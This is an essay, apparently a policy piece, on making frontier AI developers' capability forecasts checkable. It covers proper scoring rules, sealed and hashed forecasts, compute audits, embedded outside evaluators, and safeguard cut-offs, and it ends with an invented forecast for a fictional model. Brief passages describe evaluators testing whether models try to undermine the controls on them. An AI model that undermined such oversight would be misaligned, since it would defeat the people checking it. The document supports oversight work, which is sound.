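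The template also has the developer publish two test scores for each danger. The lower is the score below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the threshold. The higher is its best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score. The developer can then state how close a model is to the threshold in points on the test, and outsiders can dispute its choice of scores.

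### Grading a probability

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published the best-known way of grading probability forecasts in 1950. The forecaster's penalty is:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower penalties are better. Take a run with a true 30% chance of producing a model that crosses a threshold:

| Stated probability | Penalty if the model crosses | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty |
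|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

A developer minimizes its expected penalty by reporting honestly, whatever the real chance is. If the true chance is q and the developer states p, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The developer can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

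Some scoring rules that look sensible would reward a developer for understating a risk. If the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, a developer facing a 30% chance of the event would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% and only 0.30 for saying 0%.

The Brier score is poorly suited to rare dangers because it barely separates small probabilities. If the event happens, a developer that said 5% gets a penalty of 0.90 and one that said 0.1% gets 1.00, although the second was far more wrong. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same two forecasts get penalties of 3.0 and 6.9.

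For a range, the evaluator needs a rule that also discourages very wide answers. A common penalty for 80% ranges is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. A forecast of 40% to 60% has a penalty of 20 if the model scores 55%, and 20 + 50 = 70 if it scores 65%. A forecast of 20% to 90% has a penalty of 70 in both cases, so it does better than the narrower forecast only if the result falls more than 5 points outside the narrower range.

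Calibration is a separate check. About a fifth of the events to which a developer gives a 20% chance should happen. A developer can pass this check without knowing much, by always stating the long-run average. Weather services therefore compare their forecasters with a simple rule, such as always forecasting the usual frequency of rain for that date, and the equivalent here would be an outsider's trend line. A developer that knows its own compute and methods but cannot forecast better than the trend line has little reason to expect others to rely on its forecasts.

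### Why a handful of runs proves little

A developer may start only a few very large runs in several years, whereas a weather forecaster learns every day whether it rained. Suppose the developer makes five runs, each with a 20% chance of producing a model that crosses a threshold. The chance that none does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In that case, a developer that always forecast 5% would look excellent, with an average Brier penalty of 0.0025, while one that honestly forecast 20% would score worse, at 0.04.

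If a developer forecast a 5% chance of crossing a risk threshold on each training run, one crossing in five runs would not show that the forecast was wrong. Even if it were correct, there would be a 23% chance of at least one crossing. Two or more would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low, since the chance of that would be only about 2% if the forecast were correct. But if the true chance were 20% per run, two or more crossings would occur in only about a quarter of cases. It would also take 14 runs, or seven years at two runs a year, before the chance of seeing no crossings fell below 5%.

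A developer could make and grade many smaller forecasts, predicting scores on a hundred tasks at several points during the training run, and for its medium-sized models too. These results would arrive sooner. They are also measurements, so the developer could not confirm its own forecast by applying safeguards as a precaution.

A hundred forecasts are not a hundred independent tests, though. If the developer underestimates its new RL method, it will probably be too low on most of the tasks together, as outside panels were when they missed the same advance in training. When the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information about a general bias as this number of independent ones:

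n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between forecast errors is 0.1, a hundred forecasts provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones. If it is 0.3, they provide about as much as three, and adding a thousand more would hardly help. Errors are likely to be especially similar across successive snapshots of one run, so an evaluator learns more from forecasts about separate runs, different subjects and several developers. Success on small runs is only partial evidence about a frontier run, which usually requires extrapolating further from the models used for the forecast.

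### Reasons to shade a forecast

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares mainly about the score. A company may care much more about how others respond to the forecast. If any forecast above 10% triggers a long government review, a developer that believes the probability is 20% can report 9% and add only 0.012 to its expected Brier penalty.

Regulators could remove much of this temptation by giving every run above a certain size the same scrutiny, whatever the developer forecasts. They could also require a developer whose model scores above the top of the stated range to keep a wider safety margin for its next run. The EU's Code of Practice already partly takes this approach. An evaluator could also make its own forecast from the same trial models and ask the developer about any large difference.

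Some companies may exaggerate instead, because a prediction of astonishing abilities can attract investors and customers. Safety staff might also write 60% when they believe 20%, since people would blame them more for missing a danger than for a false alarm. But officials who see several false alarms will start to ignore the warnings. Keeping the estimate separate from the decision helps, because staff can then write 20% and still recommend every safeguard they would have wanted at 60%.

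Companies can avoid vague wording by using a standard form with a space for each number. The evaluator could refuse an incomplete form or score a missing probability as 50%. Under the second rule, if an event's true chance is 5%, a company that left the probability blank would have an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, compared with about 0.05 if it had forecast 5%, so it would have a reason to state a number.

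A developer could also steer the run to match its forecast. A team that predicted 48% might stop RL when the model reached 48%, choose whichever snapshot fitted best, or put little effort into elicitation. Stopping early produces a less capable model, but poor elicitation only hides what the model can do, so an outsider should run the final tests, on questions the developer has not seen. Such testing is technically feasible. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with the AILuminate benchmark in which, according to researchers at Google DeepMind, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The researchers thought this guarantee would matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by governments.

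### Sealed forecasts

A developer could seal its forecast by giving the full document to a third party before training. The third party would publish it on an agreed date, such as the day of release. This would make exaggeration less useful as publicity and keep commercial plans private. An evaluator or government office could still read the forecast immediately and act on any warning, but schools and employers would have to wait until it was published.

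If the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the document, a short string that a computer calculates from the text, it can later prove that nobody altered the document. Changing one digit of the forecast would give a different string. The developer has to add random characters to the text before calculating the hash, because otherwise an outsider could try every score from 0% to 100% until one produced the published string.

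A hash alone would not stop a company from sealing ten forecasts and opening only the one that came true. The third party therefore needs to accept only one forecast for each run and open it whatever the result. Medicine has had a similar problem with researchers who changed their main question after seeing the data. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling the first patient, which lets readers compare the planned outcome with the reported one. Readers could not make this comparison for GPT-4, because OpenAI did not say where it had registered its predictions.

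### Checking the compute

If a forecast assumes a certain amount of compute, somebody has to check that the developer kept to it. Simple arithmetic on chips and training days can reveal an inconsistent declaration, but not a second, undeclared cluster.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. They would have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company is not using other chips they cannot see. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that outsiders can verify the amount and allocation of compute now or will be able to in the near future.

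Lifland wants these disclosures mainly as a step towards slowing AI development, and he has medium confidence in the argument. They would also help auditors check forecasts, but his example categories are too broad for that. "AI research" could include pretraining, RL and thousands of small experiments, so a developer that moved compute from experiments to RL would report the same total. Auditors would need separate figures for the training run named in the forecast.

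He argues that if companies postpone training runs but keep improving their methods, they build up a "software overhang", and capabilities can jump suddenly in the next run. A forecaster who extended the old trend after such a delay would underestimate the next model. Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run could have a small effect of this kind, unless its research slows too.

### Evaluators inside the company

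Verified compute would show that a developer followed its plan, but not whether its forecast was a reasonable reading of the evidence. For that, an outsider needs to see the trial models and talk to the people who trained them. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the company announced that four organisations would start to work with this kind of inside access. They differ a good deal in what they will examine:

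| Evaluator | Task | Important limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | One run at first, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
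| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

None of them has the job of checking a capability forecast. Mowshowitz adds that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR comes closest to checking a forecast, because it will see snapshots and records from a very large run. If it also had a dated forecast from before the run, it could compare the model's progress with what OpenAI had expected.

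The arrangement also falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

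These limits would matter a lot for a forecast. The most informative evidence may be a message in which an engineer predicts that the next model will be far stronger than the official estimate. An evaluator who can talk only to approved staff might never hear of it. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

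An evaluator working under Transluce's terms could not publish an alarming forecast for an unreleased model. Transluce sends its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with authority over the company would know. An arrangement designed for forecasts would also need to allow the evaluator to inform a government office.

OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Some terms make such gaps visible. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly how the conditions limited its work, and Transluce will report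 which requests for access OpenAI turned down. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the exact dates of the assessment and states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers of a forecast would learn from a similar statement whether the evaluator had seen enough to judge it.

Outside evaluators often have little time. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that three researchers who investigated OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had six days on site in total. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5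 had one week, while under the EU's Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues also sort the information a company can give evaluators into training data, deployment set-up, internal test results and safeguards. For each type, they describe minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. For internal test results, these range from a yes-or-no assurance, through a description of the methods with margins of error, to full reports and transcripts.

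They had finished models in mind, so the list does not include trial runs for a planned one. The same three levels would fit them well:

- Minimal: the company confirms that its trial models support the forecast.
- Substantial: it provides the trial models' compute, losses and test scores, so that the evaluator can repeat the extrapolation.
- Comprehensive: the evaluator can test the trial models and read the training plan.

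A check is probably worthwhile only at the substantial level or above. With only a yes-or-no answer, the evaluator would be repeating the company's opinion. With the table of results, the evaluator could try other curves and see how much the forecast changes. The table reveals less than the models themselves would, but it would still contain valuable commercial information, which is a particular concern if the evaluator also works for competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest non-disclosure agreements, records of who opened which files, and accounts that expire automatically.

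*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four levels of assurance for outside checks of developers' safety claims. The lowest is a time-limited audit of one system, and the highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A single review before training would be near the lower end. An evaluator would have to stay involved until the final tests to catch a developer that steered its training run towards the forecast.

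### When to act

A forecast is of little use if nobody has decided what to do about it. Suppose that preparing safeguards before a run costs 20, in any unit, and that a dangerous model without them would cause harm of 500. If p is the chance that the model will be dangerous, the expected loss is 500p without preparation. With preparation it is 20, provided that the safeguards work. The developer should therefore prepare when:

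p × 500 > 20, or p > 4%

In general, the cut-off is the cost of preparing divided by the harm the safeguards would prevent. If they would prevent only half of the harm, the cut-off doubles to 8%.

So a developer should often prepare for something it thinks will probably not happen. An error in the forecast matters only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the cut-off. If the true probability is 20%, a developer that says 5% has made a bad forecast but still prepares, whereas one that says 3% does not prepare. When staff disagree, the rule uses the average of their forecasts. If half of them say 1% and the other half 9%, the average is 5% and the company should prepare, even though half its staff would advise against it.

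The calculation assumes that the same party pays for the safeguards and suffers the harm. If the company would bear only 25 of the 500, its own cut-off is 80%, and it could skip preparations that are clearly worthwhile for society. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the cut-off, or at least for the company to commit to one publicly, before anyone knows the forecast.

The cut-off is least helpful for the worst dangers. For a catastrophe with a harm of 5,000,000, it falls to 0.0004%. No forecasting method can show whether a model's chance is above or below that, so the company would have to prepare every time. A forecast could still help it decide which safeguards to finish first and how soon. Averages are also a poor guide to irrecoverable losses, because a society cannot make up for a gamble that destroys it by having survived most of the others.

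Often nobody can put a number on the harm. If plausible estimates of the harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack ran from 50 to 50,000, the cut-off could lie anywhere between 40% and 0.04%. A company could then pick whichever figure justified what it already wanted to do. A fixed rule is safer in these cases, such as METR's requirement that an outside party approve the safety case before each increase in scale. Tests at intervals during the training run would still be needed in case the forecast was wrong.

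Companies could prepare by redirecting resources instead of stopping. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes thresholds for automated AI research beyond which companies would have incentives to move resources out of the riskiest activities. They could, for example, shift compute and staff to running models and building new applications. The proposal applies once a threshold is exceeded, but companies could use forecasts to start the process earlier. For example, a company could draw up its plan when it sees a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold in its next training run.

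### An example

The statement below is for Heron 3, an invented model from an invented developer. The developer would give it to an outside evaluator, who would keep it from the public until release.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Date lodged | 15 February 2027 |
| Run | Pretraining from 1 March to 31 May 2027, then RL until 31 August |
| Compute | 4 × 10²⁶ operations for pretraining and 1 × 10²⁶ for RL, including compute used to generate training data |
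| Main test | 120 cyberattack tasks, version 2, which the evaluator keeps secret |
| Test conditions | Six attempts per task, 5 million tokens per attempt, evaluator's choice of tools; cheating counts as failure |
| Score of the last model | 31% under the same conditions |
| Expected score | 48%, with an 80% chance of a score between 36% and 62% |
| Other amounts of RL compute | 43% with half as much, 54% with twice as much |
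| Early-warning score | 60%; below this, the developer is confident that a model is not at its cyber threshold |
| Likely score at the threshold | 75% |
| Threshold proximity | Expected score 12 points below the early-warning score and 27 below the likely score at the threshold |
| Chance of reaching 60% | 14% |
| Chance of meeting the threshold's definition | 5%, as judged by three outside experts within 60 days of the end of training |
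| Evidence | Eight trial models, the largest with a hundredth of the planned pretraining compute; the evaluator has their scores |
| Main uncertainty | A new RL method that the developer has tried only on small models |
| Updates | 1 June, and 15 July after tests of a partly trained model |
| Action | Finish the stronger security measures before RL starts; pause RL if an update puts the chance of reaching 60% above one half |

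The stated range implies a less than 1% chance that Heron 3 will score 75%. The developer still puts the chance of a dangerous model at 5%, because real attacks may be easier for the model than the test suggests. Because 5% is above the 4% cut-off from the earlier calculation, the developer prepares for a dangerous model.

If Heron 3 scored 57%, its range would get a penalty of 26, equal to its width, and the 14% forecast would get a Brier penalty of 0.02. A score of 66% would raise these penalties to 66 and 0.74. The evaluator would then check the June and July updates to see whether the developer had noticed in time.
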